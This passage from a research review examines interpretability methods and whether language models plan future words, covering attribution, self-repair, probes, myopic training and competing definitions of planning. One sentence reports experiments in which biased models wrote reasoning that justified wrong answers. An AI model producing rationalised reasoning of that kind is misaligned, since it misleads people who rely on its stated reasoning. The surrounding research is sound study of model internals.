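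Janiak and colleagues then wrote four prompts to exploit this. One, about something in a cupboard, ended "either on the top or on the", and the model correctly predicted "bottom". Direct attribution credited the first head with favouring "bottom" over "top". But when the researchers fed that head unrelated text, its supposed contribution hardly changed, so the head could not have been using the sentence to predict the answer. Four other heads with high contributions lost them under the same treatment, as expected if they were using the text.

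That was one head in one small model, and for some time it was unclear how common such erasure was. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, have since found a related pattern in five of seven families of open models, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2. They compared the outputs of whole layers on about 100,000 tokens. The outputs of neighbouring layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, so each layer partly cancelled the output of the one before. The outputs of layers further apart were mostly unrelated or slightly similar. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show the pattern.

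An average similarity of −0.2 is substantial, because two unrelated vectors with 4,096 entries almost always have a similarity very close to zero. When Patrawala and colleagues scaled a layer's output up or down, the next layer's opposition to it rose or fell roughly in proportion. The next layer removed some directions almost entirely and strengthened others. The researchers suggest that one layer may add several candidate features and the next may remove the wrong ones, though they did not test this explanation.

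In Llama 3.1 8B, a line-break token had an average of 12.4 pairs of neighbouring layers that clearly opposed each other, compared with 7.6 for the word "sustainability". A middle-layer feature at a line break may therefore make a large direct contribution to "rabbit" that the next layer mostly removes. The counts are for whole layers, though, so they can't show what happens to any particular feature.

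### Self-repair

Ablation lets later components respond, but their responses can hide how much the ablated component was doing. McGrath and colleagues compared ablation with direct attribution in a seven-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport an athlete plays. They expected ablating a layer to do at least as much damage as removing its direct contribution alone, because later layers would also lose an input, but for most layers and prompts it did less.

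In one example, the researchers ablated attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 began to contribute more to the answer. They named this the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which normally pushed the top token's logit down, pushed it down less after the ablation. For ablations in the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

A toy model by McGrath and colleagues shows why an ablation with no effect is hard to interpret. Suppose a component writes $x$. If a later component erases it by writing $-x$ whenever $x$ is present, the output is zero whether or not the first component is ablated. If the later component is instead a backup that writes $x$ only when it is missing, the output is $x$ whether or not the first component is ablated. Ablating the first component has no effect in either case, although in the second it was producing the whole output.

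Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, later studied how this happens by ablating single attention heads in several model families on ordinary text. Repair was common but incomplete, and it varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the model did better without the head. The paper attributes perhaps 30% of the repair to normalisation, because removing a head often shortens the final vector, and dividing by a smaller scale raises the logits that remain. Some of the rest came from small groups of neurons that normally counteract the head and do so less once it is removed. Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair had a single explanation.

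Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does have one, and that components usually do not switch on to help. They asked four open models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the answer. The researchers then changed the signal in these neurons by degrees, where $\lambda = 1$ is the normal value, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neurons their value from a matching statement with the opposite answer. They found that a later component's contribution to the answer roughly followed a straight line:

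$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

If $\gamma$ is negative, the component is a counterweight that always opposes the signal, but opposes it less when the signal is weaker. For example, the later component in the left-hand column of the table above writes −1.0 when the feature is fully on, and would write −0.5 at half strength and nothing when the feature is off. A true backup's output would stay constant until the signal was weak enough and then rise.

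Of the 81 later directions that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the contributions at intermediate strengths fairly well. This is good evidence, but only for one task with a one-word answer. The researchers chose directions whose output words related to truth or falsehood, so the share of counterweights among all components could be quite different.

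Renormalisation explained at most 4.5% of the responses that Ahmad and colleagues audited, far less than Rushing and Nanda's 30%. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because deleting a whole head can shorten the residual vector a lot, while replacing one neuron's value with another natural value may not shorten it at all.

One head in GPT-2 small looks more like a backup. The model had to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that the head contributed only 0.07 to the correct name's lead over the wrong one, but 0.21 after the researchers removed the heads that normally do this job. Two measurements are too few to tell whether the head switched on or whether its contribution would rise steadily as the others weakened. Ahmad and colleagues tested ten heads in the same circuit and found that seven followed their straight-line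 rule, all seven as counterweights.

When researchers switch off a feature to test for planning, a positive result is easier to interpret than a negative one. If switching off a "rabbit" feature at the line break makes the model end the line on another word, the feature had a causal role. If the model still writes "rabbit", the feature may have been irrelevant, or other components may have compensated for its loss.

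### Effects through the normalisation scale

Direct logit attribution treats the scale $s$ as a constant, but some neurons work mainly by changing it. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied entropy neurons in the last layer of several models. These neurons have large output weights, but they write almost entirely in directions that the unembedding maps to nearly zero. GPT-2 small has about a dozen such directions in its 768-dimensional residual stream.

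Their contributions make the final vector longer. Normalisation then divides everything by a larger number, which moves the logits closer together and makes the model less confident. In the three-token example, raising $s$ from 2 to 2.5 would change the logits of "His", "rabbit" and "habit" from 3, 2 and 1.5 to 2.4, 1.6 and 1.2. "His" would still be the most likely token, but only 2.2 times as likely as "rabbit" instead of 2.7 times.

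Stolfo and colleagues set each neuron to its average activation and measured the change in the model's loss, once letting the scale change in response and once holding it fixed. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two results were much the same. For six entropy neurons, the loss changed much less when the scale was fixed, in some cases only a small fraction as much. The researchers found entropy neurons in models of up to seven billion parameters, including LLaMA 2 7B and Gemma 2B.

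A later paper, *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), describes versions of GPT-2 fine-tuned to run without LayerNorm. These versions still had the same confidence neurons, but the neurons no longer had a normalisation scale to act through.

This failure threatens claims about planning less than erasure or self-repair do. Changing the scale alters the model's confidence but mostly preserves its ranking of candidate next words, so it is unlikely to make the model choose "rabbit" over "habit". It could still distort a study that measured planning by the change in the probability of "rabbit".

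### Early layers and the limits of addition

Direct attribution is also of little use for judging early layers. McGrath and colleagues found that ablating an early layer in the Chinchilla model could have a large total effect even though the layer had almost no direct effect. Early layers mostly prepare information for later ones, and they need not write it in a form the unembedding can read. A low direct contribution from an early feature is therefore weak evidence that it is unimportant.

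John Hewitt makes a more general objection in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*. Researchers often defend the logit lens and steering by saying that the residual stream is linear. Hewitt accepts that each layer's vector is the sum of everything written before it, but argues that this fact is of very little use to them. If someone adds a vector $v$ at a middle layer, all the later layers read the altered stream and respond nonlinearly, so the other terms of the sum change too. The last vector therefore doesn't change by just $v$, or by some simple function of $v$, as it would if the model were linear in the useful sense.

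Hewitt adds that the same kind of sum can describe a network without a residual stream, by giving the latest layer a weight of 1 and all the others a weight of 0. Being able to write such a sum therefore doesn't show that the earlier layers are easy to interpret. The logits are a linear function of the normalised vector after the last layer, but this doesn't guarantee that a middle layer's vector already expresses what the model is about to write.

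This objection undermines the step from "this feature contributed 1.5" to "without this feature, the lead would be 1.5 smaller", even though the contributions in direct logit attribution do add up on a given run. Hewitt doesn't object to methods that work in practice. The logit lens often gives sensible words and steering often changes the output as intended, and on this view those results are the only justification for the methods.

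### Two features for "green"

The words a feature promotes most can be a poor guide to its total effect, as Anthropic researchers showed in a small test published in May 2026 (Goel, Kauvar and Turner, *Circuits Updates*). They asked a model for the colour of grass and looked at two features active on the same token, in similar middle layers. Both mainly promoted words for green, and both were most active on computer code that dealt with the colour green. Inhibiting one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting the other had no effect.

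The later features that each one connected to explained the difference. The feature with no effect connected mostly to features for hex codes, the strings such as 00FF00 that specify colours in web pages. The other connected to features for naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green". When Goel and colleagues asked for the hex value of green instead, inhibiting the feature that previously had no effect changed the answer from the code for green to the code for blue.

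A question about the colour of a sapphire gave a similar result. Three features seemed to stand for blue, but their connections suggested that one was for colours in general, one was for the red-green-blue system computers use, and only the third was for the name "blue". Inhibiting the third changed the answer to "red", but inhibiting either of the others did not.

To see whether this held more widely, the researchers collected 10 groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer when they inhibited it. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group by how likely each was to have this effect, and varied the information they gave it. A score of 0 means Claude always ranked the right feature first, and random guessing would average 0.5.

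| Information about each feature | Average score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Passages where it is most active | 0.457 |
| Passages and top words | 0.446 |
| Passages and downstream features | 0.381 |
| Passages, top words and downstream features | 0.355 |

Top words barely improved the ranking, and downstream features helped more, though even the best score was far from 0. The test put top words at a disadvantage because Goel and colleagues had chosen features with similar top words. Top words would probably be more useful in a random set of features. The sample was also small, at ten groups, and Goel and colleagues present the work as preliminary.

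The list of downstream features is also incomplete. To build it, the researchers multiplied the strength of the connection between two features by a measure of how much the features are active together, because many strongly connected features are never active at the same time. As Ameisen and colleagues defined this measure, it covers only connections along the residual stream at a single token position. For a "rabbit" feature at a line break, the list would show which features it excites or suppresses at the line break, but would omit every connection that runs through attention to the words of the next line.

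## What would count as planning a future word

Suppose a feature at the line break of the carrot couplet raises the score of "rabbit", and the finished line does end in "rabbit". The claim that the model planned the word still rests on three premises:

1. Before "rabbit" is due, the model has an internal representation of the word, or at least of its rhyme.
2. This representation causes the model to write "rabbit".
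3. It also causes the words in between to make room for "rabbit".

Each premise can be true while the next one is false. The line break might hold "rabbit" without any later position reading it. Or a head at "starving" might fetch "rabbit" from the line break, even though "rabbit" did not influence the earlier words in the line. Hanna and Ameisen call the first two premises together "forward planning" and the third "backward planning", and they say a model plans only when it does both.

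### A representation before the word is due

Some researchers require only the first premise. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues use "planning" for hidden states that encode properties of later output, such as the length of a response or the character a story will feature. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measures the "horizon" of a plan by how much information the model's computation on the prompt carries about each later token.

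But information about a later word can be readable even if the model never selected that word. At the line break, the residual stream probably contains traces of the carrot and of "grab it". A probe trained on enough couplets could learn to infer "rabbit" from those traces, in which case the selection would happen in the probe. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) describes this as a general problem with decoding. In one of its experiments, a probe meant to detect the path a model had not chosen could get the answer by identifying the chosen path and eliminating it.

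Ma and Rui raise a related worry about couplets. If the line break attends strongly to the last word of the first line, the line break's vector will contain the rhyme even if no later computation uses it.

Another objection is that a feature may help with later words by accident. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) distinguishes two reasons why the features at one position could contain information useful for later tokens. In pre-caching, the model computes something at the current position specifically for later use. In the "breadcrumbs" account, the features that help predict the next token also happen to be useful for later tokens.

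*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) tested this on Gemma 2 by training linear maps to predict tokens up to five places further ahead, then checking which features the maps relied on. At every distance, features that were more strongly pre-cached tended to contribute less to the predictions. This favours the breadcrumbs explanation, at least for ordinary text, where a word seldom depends on one that comes much later. A "rabbit" feature at a line break is harder to explain this way, because it helps little in predicting the next word, "His". However, the earlier word "carrot" alone might activate such a feature.

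Pre-caching and backward planning also differ. A feature for "accountant" that makes the model write "an" helps with the next token, so it isn't a pure case of pre-caching, but it is the kind of backward planning that Hanna and Ameisen look for.

### The representation causes the word

Researchers test the second premise by changing the representation and checking what the model then writes. This test can fail even when a probe succeeds. Hanna and Ameisen found that a probe could often predict which animal a story would introduce, but transplanting the activations used by the probe seldom changed the animal to the intended one.

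A positive result must be interpreted carefully too, because it may only show that the model uses the rhyme it has to match. Replacing an early-layer vector at the last word of the first line is almost the same as replacing the word itself. This would change the rhyme in any model that can rhyme, including one that improvises, using "grab it" to choose a rhyming word only when the second line is nearly finished.

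An effect at the line break is more informative, since the line break has no sound of its own. Even there, the vector might hold only a copy of the sound the model has to match. *What's the plan?* counts a rhyme family (all the words that rhyme with each other) as something a model can plan, and reports that steering towards a particular word worked much less well than steering towards a family. A rhyme family narrows down the ending but leaves open whether the line will end in "rabbit" or "habit". Someone who says that a model "planned the rhyme" could mean that it planned a rhyme family or a particular word.

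Adding a vector for "rabbit" shows that the model can use such a vector, but not that the original line depended on one. To show that, researchers have to remove or replace the representation the model computed itself.

A word can also disappear for reasons that have little to do with a plan. In an example from *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025), a small Gemma model had written `sorted(marks` and was about to continue with `, key=lambda x: x[1])`. When the researchers subtracted features that promote "1", the model closed the bracket and ended the function. Any intervention that made the model close the bracket would also have removed the "1". Subtracting unrelated features with the same strength would help to show whether the "1" disappeared because the model lost a plan or because of some other effect of the intervention. Hanna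 and Ameisen ran a similar control in their grammar tasks, where changing random active features had little effect.

Negative results are also hard to interpret. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) looked for a plan at the line break in several small open models and found none that affected the rhyme. The paper considers three explanations: the models may be too small to plan, the plan may be in a form that the transcoder features don't capture, or the models may choose the rhyme when they reach it. Its data fit the first explanation but cannot test it. Sion makes the more general point that failing to detect something limits what a particular instrument could have missed, but doesn't show that the thing is absent.

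### The words in between make room for it

The third premise is the hardest to state precisely. Hanna and Ameisen require the representation to produce a context that "licenses" the word. *What's the plan?* requires the intermediate words to make the planned one more likely, which is easier to measure. Under either version, a change in the intermediate words isn't enough. Steering towards "habit" might turn "like a starving" into "for a little", but the new words wouldn't lead to "habit" any better than the old ones.

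This premise fails in one of the animal stories. Given a story about polishing a car, the model continued it with "a small, curious fox". Many animals can be small and curious, so nothing before "fox" suggests that the model was preparing for a fox in particular.

The third premise might be too strict. Some words need no preparation, and a model could choose one early, store it and write it at the right moment without adjusting anything. A person who did this would surely say they had planned the word. The premise is still useful in practice because planning is otherwise difficult to distinguish from storing something until it is needed.

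A very small adjustment can also satisfy the premise. Writing "an" because "accountant" comes next changes only one word, while "His hunger was like a starving" leads up to "rabbit" over a whole line. Hanna and Ameisen's definition covers both, since it requires only that the planned word come later than the next token.

### Four published definitions

The four definitions differ mainly in how they test for a representation and in what they require of the words in between.

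| Source | Representation | Effect on the later word | Words in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna and Ameisen | An internal representation of the word or concept | It causes the model to write the word | It causes a context that licenses the word |
| *What's the plan?* | An earlier position encodes properties of the goal word | In successful planning, it has a causal role in producing the word | The model uses it to write them; in successful planning, they make the goal word more likely |
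| Nainani and colleagues | The word is among the top K tokens of a feature's decoder vector | Subtracting the feature removes the word | The subtraction changes the next token and at least one more before the word |
| Ma and Rui | A probe predicts the rhyme word much better here than at other positions | Replacing the vector with one from a run with another rhyme redirects the rhyme | No requirement |

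*What's the plan?* also distinguishes implicit plans, which exist only in the model's activations, from explicit ones, which the model writes out. An implicit plan can shape an explicit one. The paper cites experiments in which researchers biased models towards wrong answers and the models then wrote reasoning that justified those answers. Presumably the models' activations already represented the answers before the models wrote the reasoning.

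Ma and Rui call a position where the probe succeeds a planning-compatible representation, and one where the replacement succeeds a causally active planning site. Both terms describe where the information is, so a position can be an active site even if the words before the rhyme would have suited any other ending equally well. A site needs only a causal effect, so the last word of the first line qualifies in any model that rhymes. This is why a site at the line break is the more interesting finding.

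Nainani and colleagues give the most mechanical definition, and so the easiest to check, with two criteria. The first, future-token encoding, requires the later word $w$ to be among the top $K$ unembeds of the feature's decoder vector $d$. The second, precursor influence, requires that when the model regenerates the text with a multiple of $d$ subtracted at an earlier position, the next token changes, at least one token between it and $w$ changes, and $w$ no longer appears. A feature that meets the first criterion but affects $w$ only immediately before the model writes it counts as improvisation.

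Taken literally, these criteria exclude "an accountant", because if "an" is the next token and "accountant" follows it, there is no token between them that could change. Nainani and colleagues say their criteria work at any distance, so they may not have intended this.

Whether a test finds planning also depends on which token the researchers treat as the next one. When the Anthropic researchers suppressed "rabbit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". Its first three words match the original line, so a check at "His" would find no planning, whereas a check at the fourth word, which changed from "like" to "a", could find it.

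### Direct logit attribution as part of the definition

Nainani and colleagues use top unembeds as a criterion for planning, which makes a form of direct logit attribution part of their definition. One of their working assumptions is that a feature is "related to" a word if the word is high on the feature's list of top unembeds. A feature that affects a later word only indirectly cannot count as planning on this definition, however large its effect.

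This test excludes some of the most plausible candidates. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 models represent a rhyme such as "-ayed" with separate features for the vowel and the final consonant. These features are most active on short fragments of words, often in several spellings, and "laid" may not be among the top ten tokens of either. In a Spanish task where the model had to choose between "el" and "la", the relevant features responded to the English word for the planned noun, so a feature whose top token is "octopus" would fail the test for "pulpo". The test is also likely to miss early-layer features, which often have little direct effect.

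Hanna and Ameisen's own search, described earlier, is more lenient, because a feature can also qualify through the texts that activate it.

The list test can also admit features that have nothing to do with the word. Nainani and colleagues found features that met both criteria although only one of their top ten tokens appeared later in the text and the others seemed irrelevant to the task. A rough calculation suggests that this should happen fairly often. For each prediction, their procedure keeps between 20,000 and 30,000 feature activations, and Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. If the lists were random, the expected number with a given later token in the top ten would be about

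$$25{,}000 \times \frac{10}{256{,}000} \approx 1$$

Common tokens such as "2" or "(" may well appear on many more real lists than random ones, so the second criterion has to remove all the accidental matches.

The definition can count a feature as planning even when the feature cannot contain a decision about the future word. For example, one task begins "Write a function to find the nth tetrahedral number", and the model solves it with the formula `(n * (n + 1) * (n + 2)) // 6`. Nainani and colleagues traced a plan for the "2" in this formula back to a feature in the model's first layer, at the word "find". The words "nth tetrahedral number" come after "find", so the model's activations at "find" would have been identical if the sentence had gone on to ask for something else. Subtracting the feature did make the model switch to a different, incorrect solution, so the feature has some influence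 on the answer, but it cannot contain a decision about the tetrahedral formula.

### Hard cases

Hanna and Ameisen use a model that always writes the same token to show why decoding a future token is not enough to show planning. A probe could predict every future token, but the model has nothing to plan. Ma and Rui's comparison between positions also excludes this model, since the probe would do equally well at every position. The criteria of Nainani and colleagues would most likely exclude it too, because subtracting a feature at one position might change one token, but the usual token would return immediately afterwards.

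Their other example, a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, is more troublesome. The later numbers are predictable, but the model only needs to add two each time. Suppose that after "6" it has a feature for even numbers, with "8", "10" and "12" among its top tokens. Subtracting the feature might make the model write "7, 8, 9" and stop there. The next two tokens would change and "12" would not appear, which would satisfy both of Nainani and colleagues' criteria. Because "8, 10" does lead up to "12", Hanna and Ameisen's definition excludes this case only if "a representation of 12" means something specific to 12. The same question arises for a general rhyme feature that fits "rabbit" and "habit" equally well.

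In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent "Austin" at the word "Texas", and removing this representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later, which would be forward planning. Backward planning would also require the representation of "Austin" to help cause the model to write "is". Hanna and Ameisen don't expect this, because the model doesn't need to know the capital to write "is". "Texas" could still count as a site under Ma and Rui's looser notion, if they applied it to facts as well as rhymes.

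"An accountant" raises a different problem. If the model stores the phrase as one unit, then "an" is merely its beginning, as "rab" might be the beginning of "rabbit", and finishing a unit is not planning. Hanna and Ameisen reply that the same kind of feature also makes models write "is" in "there is 1 dog left", which is a much less plausible unit. They also tested whether the vector for "accountant" happens to point towards "an" in the unembedding. When they froze the other features so that only this direct effect remained, the interventions became much weaker, so the direct effect can't explain the whole result.

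Nainani and colleagues label a case "can't say" if the later word is already in the prompt. In one programming task, the model was about to write a condition that included "for", which was already in the prompt. Features promoting "for" met both criteria, but they might only have been responding to the earlier "for". Excluding such cases is sensible, but it means that the researchers cannot detect a real plan to repeat a word, such as a plan to repeat the first line of a poem as its last.

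They used the same label when steering broke the text. In another task, subtracting features for a minus sign produced a long run of quotation marks. This meets all the conditions for precursor influence, because the text changes and the minus sign disappears, so someone has to judge that the output is nonsense. Nainani and colleagues suggest automatic limits on repetition and on how improbable the text is. These would catch the quotation marks, but not a fluent line that is off topic. They classed only 24 of the 60 programming tasks they analysed as planning or improvisation.

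### How much the word "planning" should carry

Some of the disagreement is about the word "planning". *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) reserves it for something much more demanding than choosing a later word in advance. A planner has to know which actions are available and what each requires and changes, and then assemble them into a sequence that works even when subgoals interfere with each other. On this view, a model that gives sensible advice about organising a wedding has shown knowledge about planning, but it hasn't necessarily produced a plan that anyone could carry out.

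The field of automated planning has an exact version of this. Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, define a task by its states, its actions, a transition function $\gamma$, a starting state $s_0$ and a set of goal states $G$. A sequence of actions $a_1, \dots, a_T$ is a valid plan if each action is possible in the state where it occurs and the last state is a goal:

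$$s_t = \gamma(s_{t-1}, a_t) \text{ for every } t, \qquad s_T \in G$$

When Kambhampati and colleagues wrote, only about 12% of GPT-4's plans met this standard, and fewer did when they disguised the names of objects and actions. They concluded that models were retrieving plans rather than making them. Newer models have done better. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro outperformed the best specialised planning programs on standard competition tasks and stayed competitive with them when random strings replaced the names. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini-3-flash, without assistance, solved 97% of tasks on a benchmark that Kambhampati and colleagues had used to test earlier models.

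None of this shows whether a model plans its rhymes, because validity depends only on the finished sequence, while forward and backward planning describe how the model produced it. A model could improvise a valid plan one action at a time, and it could choose "rabbit" at the line break and still write a bad line.

One of the sceptics' arguments does concern the process. Kambhampati and colleagues point out that a model spends the same amount of computation on every token, however hard the question, and argue that it therefore can't do principled reasoning on its own. *What's the plan?* accepts that this also applies to implicit planning, but replies that models could still do simpler, heuristic kinds of planning. The reply seems right for couplets, because finding a word that rhymes with "grab it" and suits a carrot is much easier than the arbitrarily hard problems that a fixed amount of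 computation can't be guaranteed to solve.

Even so, the rhyme studies sometimes describe planning in stronger terms than they test. Hanna and Ameisen first describe it as reasoning about which actions to take, and in which order, to reach a goal, but their two conditions don't require such reasoning. Learned associations from "carrot" and "grab it" to "rabbit", and from "rabbit" to "like a starving", would satisfy both conditions without the model comparing possible lines.

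Human speech is a closer comparison. *Lexical Planning in Sentence Production Is Highly Incremental* defines linguistic planning as retrieving words and building syntax in preparation for fluent speech. This definition doesn't require a search over actions, or that the retrieved word change the words before it. According to *A Cross-Linguistic Study of Individual Differences in Speech Planning*, speakers usually begin when part of an utterance is ready and plan the rest as they talk. Researchers have proposed units of planning as small as a single speech sound and as large as a phrase, and there may be no fixed unit.

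Psychologists also disagree about when the content of a message has to be ready. *Processes of incremental message planning during conversation* contrasts two views. In one, speakers need all the information before they start if they are to speak fluently. In the other, they keep preparing and updating the message as they speak. Much of the work on couplets tests whether the model has already chosen the rhyme word at the line break, which is closer to the first view. A model that settled on "night" just before writing "in the night" would fail that test, even though it chose "night" in advance and wrote "in the" to lead up to it.

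## Whether future words can be read from hidden states

To plan a future word, a model must first represent that word before it has to output it. Researchers have tested for this in many ways, because the test requires little more than recorded activations and a probe. The studies usually use "hidden state" to mean the residual vector at one position and layer. Finding a later word in a hidden state does not by itself show planning, because the model may have computed the information for some other reason, or the word might be just as easy to guess from the preceding text.

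### Reading a few tokens ahead

Given the text "Madison Square Garden is located in", a model continues with "New York City". The hidden state at "in" has to favour "New", but it might also contain "York" and "City". In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested this on GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers, by trying to recover up to three tokens beyond the next one from a single hidden state.

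The researchers began with two linear maps. One turned the hidden state directly into scores for a later token. The other predicted the last-layer vector at the later position, which GPT-J's own unembedding then turned into scores. They also transplanted the hidden state into a run on an unrelated prompt, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", and checked whether the model continued with "New York City". Because ordinary prompts might fail to bring out information in the hidden state, they finally replaced the prompt with ten artificial token vectors, trained to make the continuation match the original.

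These are the best accuracies that *Future Lens* reports for each method, where a correct answer is the token GPT-J itself would have written:

| Method | One token beyond the next | Two beyond | Three beyond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear map to token scores | 27.5% | 19.4% | 14.7% |
| Linear map to last-layer vector | 29.2% | 19.0% | 15.8% |
| Transplant into an ordinary prompt | 20.8% | 30.0% | 36.5% |
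| Transplant into a trained prompt | 48.4% | 43.7% | 46.9% |

A baseline based only on which token tends to follow another scored 20.1% for the first column, less than half the trained prompt's score. The trained prompt worked best on hidden states from the middle layers, whereas the immediate next token was easiest to read from the last layer. Names that span several tokens, such as "New York City", were no easier to recover than other text.

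The transplant results don't cleanly measure how far ahead a hidden state encodes future words, however. Before testing for "City", the researchers gave the new run the tokens "New York", which is probably why the ordinary prompts did better further ahead. The linear maps did not get these extra tokens, and their accuracy fell. The transplanted vector also need not contain "York". If it contains some information about Madison Square Garden, that could let the model predict "York" once "New" is in the input, at that point in the new run.

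The test text was also easier than average, because Pal and colleagues used only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. Accuracy for the token after that ranged from 26% where the model was least confident to 95% where it was most confident.

On ordinary text, this kind of information extends only a few tokens ahead. As a control for their work on couplets, Ma and Rui trained linear probes on 1,000 passages from the Pile, a large collection of training text, and tested them on 200 more. They counted a probe as right if its top five guesses included the model's later token. Accuracy fell steadily with distance in all three models tested. At eight tokens ahead, the probes did no better than a baseline that used only token frequencies.

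### Whether the model computed it for later tokens

Hidden states could contain information about tokens beyond the next one for two reasons. The model may compute that information for use at later tokens, which is called pre-caching, or the information may be a by-product of predicting the next token, which is called breadcrumbs. In *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine separated the two by changing how they trained the model. Pre-caching develops only if training rewards it, so a model that relies on breadcrumbs should do almost as well when training doesn't reward pre-caching.

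Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss at every position. The loss at position $j$, written $\ell_j$, depends on how the model used its weights at that position and at all earlier ones. If $\nabla_i \ell_j$ is the part of the gradient that comes from their use at position $i$, the whole gradient is

$$\sum_i \Big(\nabla_i \ell_i + \sum_{j>i} \nabla_i \ell_j\Big)$$

The first term favours computations at position $i$ that improve the prediction made there. The second favours computations that improve later predictions, and the researchers' "myopic" training omits it. A myopic model can still use attention to read what it computed at earlier positions, but it isn't trained to compute anything there specifically for later use. The difference in loss between a myopic model and a normally trained one, which the paper calls the myopia gap, measures how much pre-caching helps.

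The researchers first tried a task that was meant to require pre-caching. At each position $n$, a two-layer transformer receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$, which is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. The correct output is

$$y_n = z_n \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) + (1 - z_n)\,x_n$$

When the switch is off, the model only has to repeat the current number. When it is on, the model has to add up the sines of the previous ten numbers. Computing all ten sines at once is hard for such a small network, and it is much easier to compute each one when its number arrives. The sine of $x_n$ is useless for the output at position $n$, so a model that computes it there is pre-caching.

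Normally trained models did this. A linear probe could read $\sin(10\,x_n)$ from the first layer's output at position $n$. The probe could not have computed the sine itself, because this sine has almost no linear relationship to $x_n$. The models pre-cached even with $p = 0.01$, when there is about a 90% chance ($0.99^{10}$) that none of the next ten outputs needs a given sine. Their scaled loss in that case was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for myopic models and 1.26 for a model that always answered zero.

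Ordinary text gave a very different result. The researchers trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from scratch on passages of 64 tokens:

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

Removing the incentive to pre-cache raised GPT-2's loss by 0.12, while removing access to earlier positions raised it by 2.05. GPT-2 therefore gets most of the benefit of its context from breadcrumbs. The myopic model even did slightly better than the ordinary one near the start of a text, where there was little earlier computation to use.

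The researchers also measured how much normal training worsens next-token prediction in order to help predict later tokens. They trained another model to optimize only next-token prediction while it read earlier hidden states from a frozen, normally trained model. Its loss was 3.26, only 0.02 lower than the normally trained model's.

Pre-caching seems to matter more in larger models. In the open Pythia models, the myopia gap grew with model size, from 70 million parameters to 2.8 billion, the largest tested. The researchers had too little data to train the larger models from scratch, so they fine-tuned existing ones. The myopic versions therefore started with whatever pre-caching the original training produced, which makes the size of the gap harder to interpret.

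Average loss is also a poor guide to what a model does in verse. Very little ordinary text rhymes, so a model could prepare a rhyme at every line break with hardly any effect on its average loss.

### Tasks that reward looking further ahead

For their couplet experiment, Ma and Rui had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 1,200 couplets, then removed the second lines. Each model under study wrote its own second lines. After "She felt a sudden sense of fright," for example, a model might write "and hoped that dawn would end the night." The researchers trained probes on 1,000 of these couplets to predict the rhyme word the model later wrote, and tested them on the other 200.

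The rhyme word came eight tokens after the line break on average. Probes on ordinary text had found nothing useful at that distance, but probes at the line break in couplets did far better. The comparison favors couplets, though, because only a few words are likely to rhyme with "fright", while almost any token can come eighth in ordinary text. A probe that detected only the sound of "fright" could learn that it is often rhymed with "night".

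Comparing positions within the same couplets is more informative. In Gemma-3, probes for the rhyme word were clearly more accurate at the line break than at the first token of the second line. The two positions should give about the same accuracy if the line break held only general information about the poem. The largest difference in any layer rose from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter one. In the Qwen3 and Llama-3 families, models of up to 8 billion parameters showed no clear difference, but the largest model in each family did. Choosing the layer with the largest difference exaggerates these figures somewhat, though probably not enough to explain a difference of 0.38.

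Even so, as Ma and Rui suggest, the hidden state at the line break may hold only a copy of the rhyme that the model does not use. The growth with scale does not rule this out, since larger models might copy more. Ma and Rui also warn that Claude's couplets may have regularities that a probe can exploit.

The distance that a model looks ahead varies with the task in other settings too. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues trained small GPT-style models on an invented grammar and on finding paths through random graphs. They wanted to avoid probes, because a probe can do some of the work itself. Instead, they trained a network to compress each group of hidden states into one of a limited number of codes. They then measured how much the code $A$ for the model's processing of the prompt revealed about the code $B$ for its state at a later output token,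 using mutual information:

$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

The mutual information is zero if the two codes are unrelated, and it grows the better one code predicts the other. Its value also depends on the number of codes and on how the network compresses the states, so the researchers compare values only within an experiment. They do not treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning.

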